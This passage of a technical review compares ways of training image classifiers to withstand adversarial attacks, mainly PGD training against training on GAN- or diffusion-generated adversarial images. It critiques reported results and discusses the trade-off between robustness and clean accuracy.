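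Generated images helped too. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, ℓ∞ PGD training with 50 million diffusion-generated images and a budget of 4/255 scored 51.5%. Without generated images, networks scored 37.3% at the same budget and about 41% at 8/255. Other training details may have differed, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that training on perturbations of more images improves resistance to some attacks that fall outside the ℓ∞ ball around every training image. PixMix, which alters training images without a generative model, raised the score at 4/255 from 37.3% to 45.1%.

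Kaufmann and colleagues excluded attacks that depend on a generative model because such attacks are hard to bound and can be unstable. Every attack in their benchmark also starts from an existing photograph. The results therefore provide little evidence about latent search, or about an attacker who makes a new image from scratch.

### A test of coverage

Researchers could measure coverage directly by extending Wong and Kolter's test. They would collect adversarial images from many sources, such as PGD, several unrelated generators and staged photographs, and have people confirm the labels. For each image, they would search the codes of the generator being tested for the closest output. They should also check whether the classifier makes the same mistake on both images, because an output that is close in pixel distance may lack the detail that fools the classifier.

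A training experiment would then show whether better coverage produces a more robust classifier. Separate classifiers would train against one generator, two, four and so on, each with the same total number of images and new adversarial examples. A PGD-trained classifier would be the comparison. The final attack would come from a generator with a different design and different training images, fine-tuned against each finished classifier, and people would label the results. If the attack's success rate fell steadily as the number of training generators grew, their combined coverage would be growing. If it stayed near the 80% that Dunn and colleagues saw, training against each generator would be adding little robustness beyond that generator's own images.

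## Robustness measured side by side

No group seems to have run that experiment, but several have trained one classifier on generated adversarial images and another on PGD images, then attacked each classifier with both kinds of image. Each classifier is usually more robust than the other to the attack it was trained on. Tests with attacks that neither classifier was trained on are more informative, as are tests of classifiers trained on both kinds of image.

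### Six training methods on LSUN

In 2021, Poursaeed and colleagues published the broadest comparison. They trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of scene in LSUN photographs and tested each one against five attacks. The spatial attack bends the picture slightly, the recolouring attack shifts its colours, and the perceptual attack searches within a fixed LPIPS distance. They trained one classifier on each of these three attacks. AdvProp, another method in the comparison, trains on clean and PGD images but gives each kind its own normalisation layers.

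| Training | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
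| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |

PGD training beat StyleGAN training by 17 points under the PGD attack but lost to it under every other attack. The 72-point gap under the StyleGAN attack is weak evidence for StyleGAN training, which used the same generator and the same kind of search. The spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks are fairer tests because neither method trained on them, and StyleGAN training led by 43, 14 and 26 points respectively.

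Poursaeed and colleagues also report a mean accuracy under unseen attacks of 42.1% for StyleGAN training and 13.0% for PGD training. Each mean leaves out the attack used in that method's training, so the two cover different attacks. Over the three attacks that were new to both methods, the means are 43.0% and 15.3%, so StyleGAN training still has the higher mean. The published mean for AdvProp, 22.7%, wrongly includes PGD, which AdvProp uses in training. Without PGD, the mean is 14.0%.

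An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest score in each row may matter more than the mean. That score is 28.9% for StyleGAN training, 18.3% for perceptual training and 2.8% for PGD training. Perceptual training doesn't need an image generator, yet it came within two points of StyleGAN training under PGD, spatial and perceptual attacks. However, its clean accuracy was 17 points lower.

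The PGD column is hard to interpret because the paper gives no budget or number of steps for the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues state a norm-bounded budget only for a separate test of clean accuracy, where ε = 4, presumably out of 255. They did not report AutoAttack results. On CIFAR-10, which has a public leaderboard for comparison, they reported only clean accuracy and 76.4% accuracy under their own attack. They also did not specify whether they reran the StyleGAN search on each finished classifier. No independent replication seems to exist.

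### Training in pixels, in latent codes, or in both

A latent attack on a real photograph needs a code from which the GAN can reproduce it. GANs usually reproduce photographs only roughly, so the picture changes before the attack begins. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by replacing the photographs with GAN images. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and built the training set from the closest StyleGAN image to each one. They built the test set the same way from 7,200 test photographs. Every image x in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has a code w for which the generator's output g(w) is exactly x.

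Their method, dual manifold training, searches for the worst image twice:

min_θ E[ max L(θ, g(w) + δ, y) + max L(θ, g(w + λ), y) ]

The first search adds δ to the pixels, changing each value by at most 4/255. The second adds λ to the code, changing each entry by at most 0.02. Both searches run PGD for five steps, and the classifier trains on both results. Lin and colleagues call the method DMAT, an abbreviation that other papers use for diffusion-augmented PGD training.

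*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table combines the two papers' results.

| Training | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, latent | OM-ImageNet, PGD | OM-ImageNet, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
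| PGD only | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent only | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training on one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other. This is expected because a generator's outputs form a thin surface and most PGD perturbations point away from it. Training on both kept nearly all the robustness to PGD and most of the robustness to latent attacks. The ImageNet results in Xiao, Yang and colleagues' paper match those of Lin and colleagues in every figure but one, so they are not an independent replication.

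The latent scores on the two photographic datasets are low even after latent training, perhaps partly because some of the attacked images have wrong labels.

These results also cast doubt on the LSUN experiment. Latent training alone left at most 3.2% accuracy under PGD on all three datasets, whereas StyleGAN training scored 39.4% on LSUN without using PGD examples. One possible reason is that StyleGAN training also alters the noise variables, while Lin and colleagues changed only w. The noise variables control fine detail and might produce changes more like PGD's. But a small PGD budget, too few steps or gradient masking would also explain the high score. Running AutoAttack with a stated budget would help distinguish these explanations.

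### Attacks that neither search used

Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers with fog, snow, elastic bending, Gabor noise, JPEG changes and ℓ2 perturbations, all optimised to cause errors. Mean accuracy across these six attacks on OM-ImageNet was 36.5% after PGD training, 18.5% after latent training and 42.7% after training on both. Training on generated adversarial images alone therefore gave much less robustness to these attacks than PGD training, but combining the two gave the most.

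The gain also held on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the generator's surface. The means there were 35.1%, 21.9% and 41.3%. Robustness to PGD fell slightly, from 37.3% with PGD training to 34.6% with both methods. The means exclude a seventh attack, based on the ℓ1 norm. Its published scores for all the defended classifiers match to a hundredth of a point across the two tests, which suggests a copying error.

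With TRADES as the pixel method, adding the latent search raised mean accuracy over the six attacks from 39.0% to 44.3%. But it lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.1% to 42.6%, and under snow and Gabor noise by about one percentage point each.

Some of dual manifold training's gain over PGD training might come from the extra search, because it makes two adversarial images at every update and PGD training makes one.

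### What AutoAttack changed

Lin and colleagues said their method was about as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as PGD training, but they tested it only with PGD and similar gradient attacks. Four of the five researchers later worked on *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used AutoAttack. The team trained the same kind of network in several ways on CIFAR-10 photographs. The usual ℓ∞ budget was 8/255.

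| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.9% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| PGD with a budget of 16/255 | 52.8% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 33.0% | 27.0% |
| TRADES | 53.9% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 32.6% | 22.7% |
| Dual manifold | 45.0% | 34.1% | 56.7% | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Joint search with a GAN | 47.0% | 43.1% | 39.4% | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| Joint search with a flow | 53.2% | 47.5% | 59.7% | 28.8% | 22.7% |

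Dual manifold training was about 5 points less accurate than PGD training under PGD and nearly 11 points less accurate under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have missed more than half of the gap. Outside the ℓ∞ ball, it beat PGD training by 10 to 12 points on the last three attacks. TRADES provided much of this benefit without a generator, especially against elastic bending. Doubling the PGD budget also helped, but it cut clean accuracy from 84.2% to 68.9%.

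Lau and colleagues attributed the loss inside the ball to the GAN's inexact copies of real photographs. They replaced it with a normalising flow, a generator made entirely of reversible steps. A flow G can convert any photograph x into a code G⁻¹(x) and recover it exactly. The code has as many numbers as the image, so the argument about thin surfaces doesn't apply. Their joint search changes both the code and the pixels of a single image:

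max L(θ, G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ, y)

The last two rows of the table differ only in the generator. Switching from the GAN to the flow raised accuracy by 4 points under AutoAttack and by 20 points under elastic bending, but lowered it by 3 points under ℓ2 attacks. Robustness therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the generator reproduces real images.

The flow's benefit inside the ball depended on the baseline. Compared with plain PGD training, the joint search raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points. When Lau and colleagues added it to TRADES, that accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, from 48.9% to 49.1%, but the elastic score rose by 4 points, from 54.7% to 58.7%.

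### Four networks trained together

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, combined generated and PGD examples in a method called PUAT. It trains four networks:

- **Generator:** turns a random code z and a label y into an image G(z, y).
- **Attacker:** takes the same z and y and outputs a new code A(z, y), from which the generator makes an adversarial image.
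- **Discriminator:** takes an image and a label together and estimates whether they are a genuine pair.
- **Classifier:** learns to label the images correctly. This is the network that PUAT is meant to make robust.

Suppose the generator turns a code z and the label "ship" into an ordinary picture of a ship. A learned attacker changes the code, not the pixels, to try to produce another ship that the classifier misclassifies as a truck. The classifier then trains on that image with the label "ship". The attacker is rewarded for a high classification loss, so whether the image remains a ship depends largely on the generator.

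The discriminator helps match images with labels. It compares real labelled photographs with two kinds of imitation: generated images with their intended labels, and unlabelled photographs with the classifier's predictions as labels. PUAT can therefore learn from unlabelled photographs.

In theory, a good enough generator and attacker would also cover PGD examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the same norm budget, the best possible attack function raises the average loss as much as searching around each image separately. The proof allows the function to choose the worst point for each image independently. A trained attacker with a limited number of parameters may not be able to do this, as the experiments with learned attackers inside the norm ball showed.

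The generator may also miss part of the data, which PGD can still reach by perturbing real photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore add ordinary PGD examples to the training loss:

L_clean + λ · L_generated + γ · L_GAN + β · L_PGD

On CIFAR-10, the weights are λ = 10, γ = 0.03 and β = 6. PUAT's robustness inside the norm ball is therefore not evidence that generated images can replace PGD.

### PUAT with few labels

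Zhang and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and treated the other 46,000 as unlabelled. For SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used 72,257 unlabelled images. They compared PUAT with TRADES, with diffusion-augmented PGD training, and with robust self-training, which guesses labels for the unlabelled images and runs PGD on the whole set. All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255.

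| Training | Unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | No | 55.27% | 29.97% | 26.77% | 15.71% | 13.31% |
| Diffusion-augmented PGD | No | 56.57% | 28.69% | 23.32% | 55.41% | 47.26% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 71.80% | 44.73% | 41.81% | 50.60% | 43.74% |
| PUAT | Yes | 83.02% | 45.10% | 43.74% | 59.19% | 33.37% |

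On CIFAR-10, PUAT beat TRADES by 17 points under AutoAttack, but robust self-training beat TRADES by 15 points using the same unlabelled images and no generator. Most of PUAT's lead therefore probably comes from the extra data. Its remaining lead of 1.9 points over robust self-training is about one standard deviation of robust self-training's score across three random choices of labelled images. PUAT has a much clearer advantage in clean accuracy.

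The diffusion baseline is also much weaker than in other papers. Its diffusion model and classifier had only the 4,000 labelled images to learn from, and the classifier reached 23.32% accuracy under AutoAttack. With all 50,000 labelled images, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached more than 63% with the same classifier design. PUAT's result may be useful to someone with few labels, but it doesn't show that PUAT would beat diffusion-augmented PGD training on the full dataset.

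On SVHN, PUAT's accuracy was nearly 26 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a drop of 2 to 8 points for the other methods. Two of the baselines scored higher than PUAT under AutoAttack. This result, which Zhang and colleagues report themselves, contradicts their claim that PUAT leads under all attacks on every dataset, except in a few cases involving latent attacks.

Such a large drop suggests gradient masking, but the figure may be wrong. Its reported standard deviation over the three random splits is 0.00, while PUAT's clean accuracy varied by about a percentage point. Finding out would require rerunning AutoAttack on the trained classifiers.

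Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight λ on generated adversarial images and kept the rest of the method the same. Both clean and robust accuracy rose as λ went from 0 to 10, then fell at 20. This is better evidence that the generated images help than the comparison with TRADES, because the unlabelled data stayed the same. However, robust accuracy here is the average over PGD, AutoAttack and two latent attacks, so the gain may be mainly against the latent attacks.

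### Latent attacks that are too weak

PUAT was more accurate under latent search than on clean, real photographs, scoring 92.6% versus 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% versus 92.3% on SVHN. Robust self-training showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with 89.0% under the attack and 71.8% on clean photographs. The generated images were apparently much easier to classify than real ones, and the search did not make them hard enough to cancel the difference.

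The attack was a version of Song and colleagues' latent search. These accuracy scores include failed searches, which their success rates leave out, but a real attacker can keep trying new latent codes. A classifier can therefore score high on this test and still be easy to fool.

Using the same latent budget doesn't make attacks comparable across generators, because a latent distance of 0.1 can change the image by different amounts. With that budget, a latent PGD attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 35.0% in Zhang and colleagues' test and to 3.4% in Xiao, Yang and colleagues' test. The classifiers also differed, but the attacks clearly weren't equally strong in practice.

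Ordinary generated images also helped against latent attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, diffusion-augmented PGD training beat TRADES by 54.2% to 42.7% under latent PGD and by 81.4% to 64.6% under latent search. Its clean accuracy was only about a point higher, and it did worse than TRADES under AutoAttack. The diffusion images contained no latent attacks, so part of the apparent robustness may reflect exposure to generated images rather than resistance to the attacks.

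### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result in favour of generated adversarial images concerns detectors that classify pictures as real or AI-made. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) collected 6,000 adversarial images by changing the starting noise of the image generator Stable Diffusion until a detector mistook its output for a real photograph. The correct label is "AI-made" whatever the picture shows, so this task avoids the labelling problem that affects other latent attacks.

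Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned a detector on these images and tested it on pictures from eight generators. Its average accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 79.2% for the original detector and 82.3% to 83.1% for detectors trained on PGD examples with three different budgets. A new latent attack on the fine-tuned detector succeeded for 25% of prompts, down from 75% for the original detector.

The 94.6% figure is accuracy on unfamiliar generators, not robustness inside a norm ball. Zhou and colleagues also made their PGD examples in advance against the original detector, whereas PGD training makes new ones at every step. Their result shows that a detector can learn something from latent examples that it does not learn from fixed PGD examples, but they did not compare latent examples with PGD training as Mądry and colleagues defined it.

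Other recent work fits the earlier pattern of each method failing against the other's attack. *NatADiff* (2025) tested adversarially trained ResNet and Inception classifiers on images from a diffusion attack and found no meaningful gain in robustness. *StyleAT* (September 2026), a paper on face recognition, combines latent adversarial examples with PGD examples made in a few steps, because some attacks that visibly edit a face also seem to make imperceptible pixel changes. Adding the PGD examples did not reduce robustness to the paper's own latent attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also finds that language models benefit from combining the two approaches.

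None of these papers compares StyleGAN training or PUAT with a state-of-the-art diffusion-augmented PGD classifier on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

### Design of a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to separate the effect of adversarial search from the effect of extra images. That would take at least five classifiers with the same architecture:

| Training images | Purpose |
|---|---|
| PGD examples from real images | Baseline |
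| PGD examples from real and ordinary generated images | Measures what extra images add to PGD training |
| Real and ordinary generated images, with no attack | Control for latent training |
| Real images and generated adversarial images | Measures what latent search adds to the control |
| PGD examples from real and generated images, plus generated adversarial images | Measures what latent search adds to the best PGD method |

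Every classifier would have access to the same labelled and unlabelled photographs. A single generator, trained only on those photographs, would produce all the generated images. Each method would get the same total computing time and the same number of trial runs to choose settings. Otherwise, a carefully tuned new method might beat a baseline with default settings. Researchers would also use early stopping in every training run and repeat each one several times.

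The main test of robustness inside the norm ball would be AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. An ℓ2 test and attacks such as fog and elastic bending would measure robustness to other changes. Researchers should report the score for each attack and the share of images classified correctly under all of them, because an average can hide a complete failure on one attack.

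The latent attack needs a generator that none of the classifiers trained with, preferably one of a different design. Researchers would run a new search against each trained classifier, with the same number of steps and restarts every time. They would also measure accuracy on that generator's unaltered images. If a classifier gets 95% of those right and 60% after the attack, the search clearly had an effect. From the 60% alone, a reader couldn't tell a weak attack from a robust classifier.

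Distance in latent space isn't comparable across generators, so researchers could use human labels to set equivalent limits. For each generator, they could increase the latent budget until annotators gave the intended label to fewer than, say, 95% of a random sample of altered images. Annotators would still need to check the images that fooled each classifier.

The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish the methods' scores. Zhang and colleagues used 500 test images for a small ImageNet experiment in which PUAT scored 27.4% under PGD and robust self-training scored 26.5%. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, or about five images, while the sampling error of each score is about two points. With 10,000 images, the sampling error would be below half a point.

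The comparison between the second and fifth classifiers would matter most for current practice. If the fifth did better against the unfamiliar generator and about as well under AutoAttack, latent search would be worth adding to diffusion-augmented PGD training. If the two did equally well, ordinary generated images would be enough without the search. The fourth classifier would test the stronger claim that generated adversarial images can replace PGD. Given the results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and OM-ImageNet, that classifier would probably fail under AutoAttack.

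## Effects on clean accuracy

Most images that a classifier receives in ordinary use are unmodified, so any loss of clean accuracy affects users all the time. On LSUN, clean accuracy was 88.9% with ordinary training, 81.2% with PGD training and 89.5% with StyleGAN training. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to the training images, because StyleGAN's images stay close to real photographs and PGD's do not. Another view is that robustness inside a norm ball reduces clean accuracy however a classifier learns it, and that StyleGAN training avoids the loss only by providing less of that robustness.

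### A problem where robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

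Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of the signal, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which lowers the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

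| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with 96% clean accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |

The limits in the last two rows apply to every classifier. The reliable feature is wrong for 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify at least four-fifths of these correctly, which it can do only by relying on the weak features. An attacker can take an input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is correct and shift its weak features until it looks exactly like one of these inputs. The classifier then gives it the label it would give that input, which is wrong whenever the classifier is right about that input. Inputs with a correct reliable feature make up 95% of the data,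 and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right under attack, or 19% of the total.

More training data does not help in this model, because no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate. In the models of Schmidt and colleagues, a robust classifier exists but is hard to find with few examples.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. They also trained linear MNIST classifiers without any attack, using only the pixels most strongly related to the label. These classifiers were fairly robust, and adding the weaker pixels made them more accurate but less robust.

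*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that the more accurate ones are easier to fool. According to its fitted formula, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them vulnerable.

### How far apart the classes are

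Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap the way the classes in this model do. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If every such distance is more than twice the attack budget ε, the ℓ∞ balls of radius ε around images of different classes don't overlap.

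| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. The MNIST distances are also large enough for the perturbation budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

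Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class that could produce the image nearest to it. An image changed by less than r is less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual perturbation budget.

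The proof depends on the distances between all possible images, but the table covers only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test, even though the trade-off provably exists there. Among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 noisy features each, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far above the 0.12 required. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore don't rule out the trade-off.

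The performance of PGD-trained networks on their training images is better evidence for this side. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Schmidt and colleagues had found a similar gap between training and test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

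If poor generalisation causes the loss of clean accuracy, standard remedies should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, which closed about half of the gap to ordinary training with dropout (96.7%). On CIFAR-10, dropout helped the most robust TRADES network under attack but raised its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 84.7%, compared with about 94% for ordinary training.

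### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argued that the dispute mixes up two kinds of robustness. They separated adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, the set of realistic images, from those that lie off it. To make on-manifold examples, they did the following:

1. Train a separate generative model for each class. Its encoder turns an image into a short latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image.
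2. Encode an image x to obtain its code z.
3. Use gradient steps to find the change ζ to the code that most raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image.

In symbols, the search is

max L(θ, dec(z + ζ), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

A decoder trained only on 8s should keep producing 8s, which helps preserve the label. The resulting changes had some meaning, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues also built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, which they rotated, resized and shifted by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly and did not need to learn it.

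They used the letters to check where PGD examples lie. For each example, they searched for the closest image on the manifold and almost always found the original, unperturbed letter. PGD had therefore moved the image almost straight off the manifold. A rougher test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of PGD against normally trained networks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to PGD seemed largely separate from generalisation.

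"Essentially" is a little strong, because test error is an average, and a classifier that makes few mistakes on random images may still make some that an attacker looking for the worst case can find. But the distinction explains why training on generated adversarial images can raise clean accuracy without providing norm-ball robustness. It also fits the results of Xiao, Yang and colleagues, whose networks trained only on latent attacks had almost no robustness to PGD.

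Stutz and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy of PGD training to the network having to learn noise-like patterns in addition to the task itself. On the font letters, PGD training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. They took this as evidence that a network can be both robust and accurate. But the ordinary network might also improve with the extra images, so the result doesn't show that the gap disappears when both methods have the same data.

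They also objected that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' problem changes the true label. In the numerical example above, the reliable feature favours the original class by 19 to 1. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the other class by more than 60 million to 1, so anyone who knew the statistics would choose the other class. This objection is convincing if probability defines the true label, but it is weaker for photographs, where people decide the label and may not notice the weak features.

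### Clean accuracy after training on generated attacks

If on-manifold robustness is close to generalisation, training on realistic adversarial images should raise clean accuracy, but training on unrealistic ones might not. Poursaeed and colleagues' results mostly fit this. The "signed steps" in the table are small pixel changes limited to 4, presumably out of 255.

| Adversarial training images | Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
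|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | +0.6 |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ | 95.7% | 96.2% | +0.5 |
| StyleGAN | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | +0.4 |
| Latent search | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | −1.3 |
| Latent search | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | −1.4 |
| Latent search | CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | −1.1 |
| Signed steps, at most 2 | LSUN | 88.9% | 88.4% | −0.5 |
| Signed steps, at most 5 | LSUN | 88.9% | 87.8% | −1.1 |
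| PGD | LSUN | 88.9% | 81.2% | −7.7 |

Using a generator doesn't guarantee better clean accuracy, since the latent-search method of Song and colleagues also uses one. In Poursaeed and colleagues' plot of face-image features, their StyleGAN images mixed with the real faces, while the latent-search images were more separate.

The comparison with PGD exaggerates the advantage of StyleGAN images. StyleGAN training uses short searches and keeps half of each batch clean. When Poursaeed and colleagues limited the pixel attack to a few steps to make it more comparable, clean accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Most of the 7.7-point loss therefore seems to depend on the attack's strength and how it is used in training, although even the weak pixel attacks did worse than StyleGAN images.

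The StyleGAN gains are also small. The 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 amounts to 40 of the 10,000 test images. But Poursaeed and colleagues found gains on every dataset they tried. A classifier that told cars from cats improved from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs, which it had not trained on. However, there was no control trained on ordinary StyleGAN images, so the gains could come from the extra images instead of the attack. The cause of PUAT's higher clean accuracy is similarly uncertain.

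### Adversarial mixing and a random control

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) includes a control without the adversarial search. The full method finds StyleGAN variables that reproduce a training photograph, keeps the coarse ones, and replaces the fine ones, which mainly affect colour, with those of a random generated image. It then adjusts the fine variables to raise the classifier's loss, from up to five random starts. The control, called random mixing, uses random fine variables without adjusting them.

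The table shows clean accuracy on four CelebA tasks. Gowal, Qin and colleagues named only one of the attributes because they considered the others sensitive.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| Random mixing | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
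| Adversarial mixing | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Adversarial mixing gave clean accuracy 0.9 to 3.1 points higher than random mixing, so here the search helped more than adding varied images alone. PGD training usually lowered clean accuracy, but with the smaller budget it raised accuracy on smiling by 0.9 points.

Poursaeed and colleagues criticised adversarial mixing because it needs a slow search for the variables of every training photograph and changes only fine features. They also pointed out that it can do worse than random mixing. The evidence for this is an experiment in which Gowal, Qin and colleagues used a linear classifier on digits coloured red, green or blue. They varied how often the generator's training digits were red, then tested on digits split evenly among the three colours.

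| Generator's training digits | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

The criticism is correct for the first row. When all three colours are common, random sampling produces them without a search, and Gowal, Qin and colleagues suggested that unstable adversarial training might explain adversarial mixing's lower score. When green and blue are rare, random sampling almost never produces them, but the search can still find them because the classifier gets them wrong. With a convolutional network and a wider range of colours, adversarial mixing scored slightly higher than random sampling even without bias, at 99.19% to 99.11%. Whether the search is worth doing therefore depends on how often random sampling would produce the difficult images anyway. Poursaeed and colleagues' method needs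 the same comparison with random sampling.

### AdvProp and the normalisation layers

PGD examples can also raise clean accuracy if the network processes them differently from clean images. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation caused part of the usual drop in clean accuracy. A batch normalisation layer rescales a network's features using their mean and spread over a batch of images. If the batch contains both clean and attacked images, these statistics fit neither group well.

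The AdvProp method uses main normalisation layers for clean images and auxiliary ones for attacked images, and shares all the other weights. For every clean batch, it runs PGD using the auxiliary layers, computes the loss on the clean and attacked images through their respective layers, and updates the network on the sum. After training, the classifier uses only the main normalisation layers.

On ImageNet, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 gave 76.7% accuracy. Training on clean and PGD images with shared layers lowered this by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 points. AdvProp also improved the accuracy of a much larger network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

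Separate layers were not always necessary, since EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% accuracy with shared ones. Xie and colleagues attributed this to the size of the network and to their small perturbation budget of 4. Earlier work that found a loss in accuracy had used a budget of 16. Small networks did best with a budget of 1. When a smaller EfficientNet trained on PGD examples alone, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

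In Poursaeed and colleagues' LSUN comparison, AdvProp with PGD images reached 89.4% clean accuracy, almost the same as StyleGAN training. Training on PGD examples therefore doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy, and the source of the training images can't be the only cause of any drop in accuracy.

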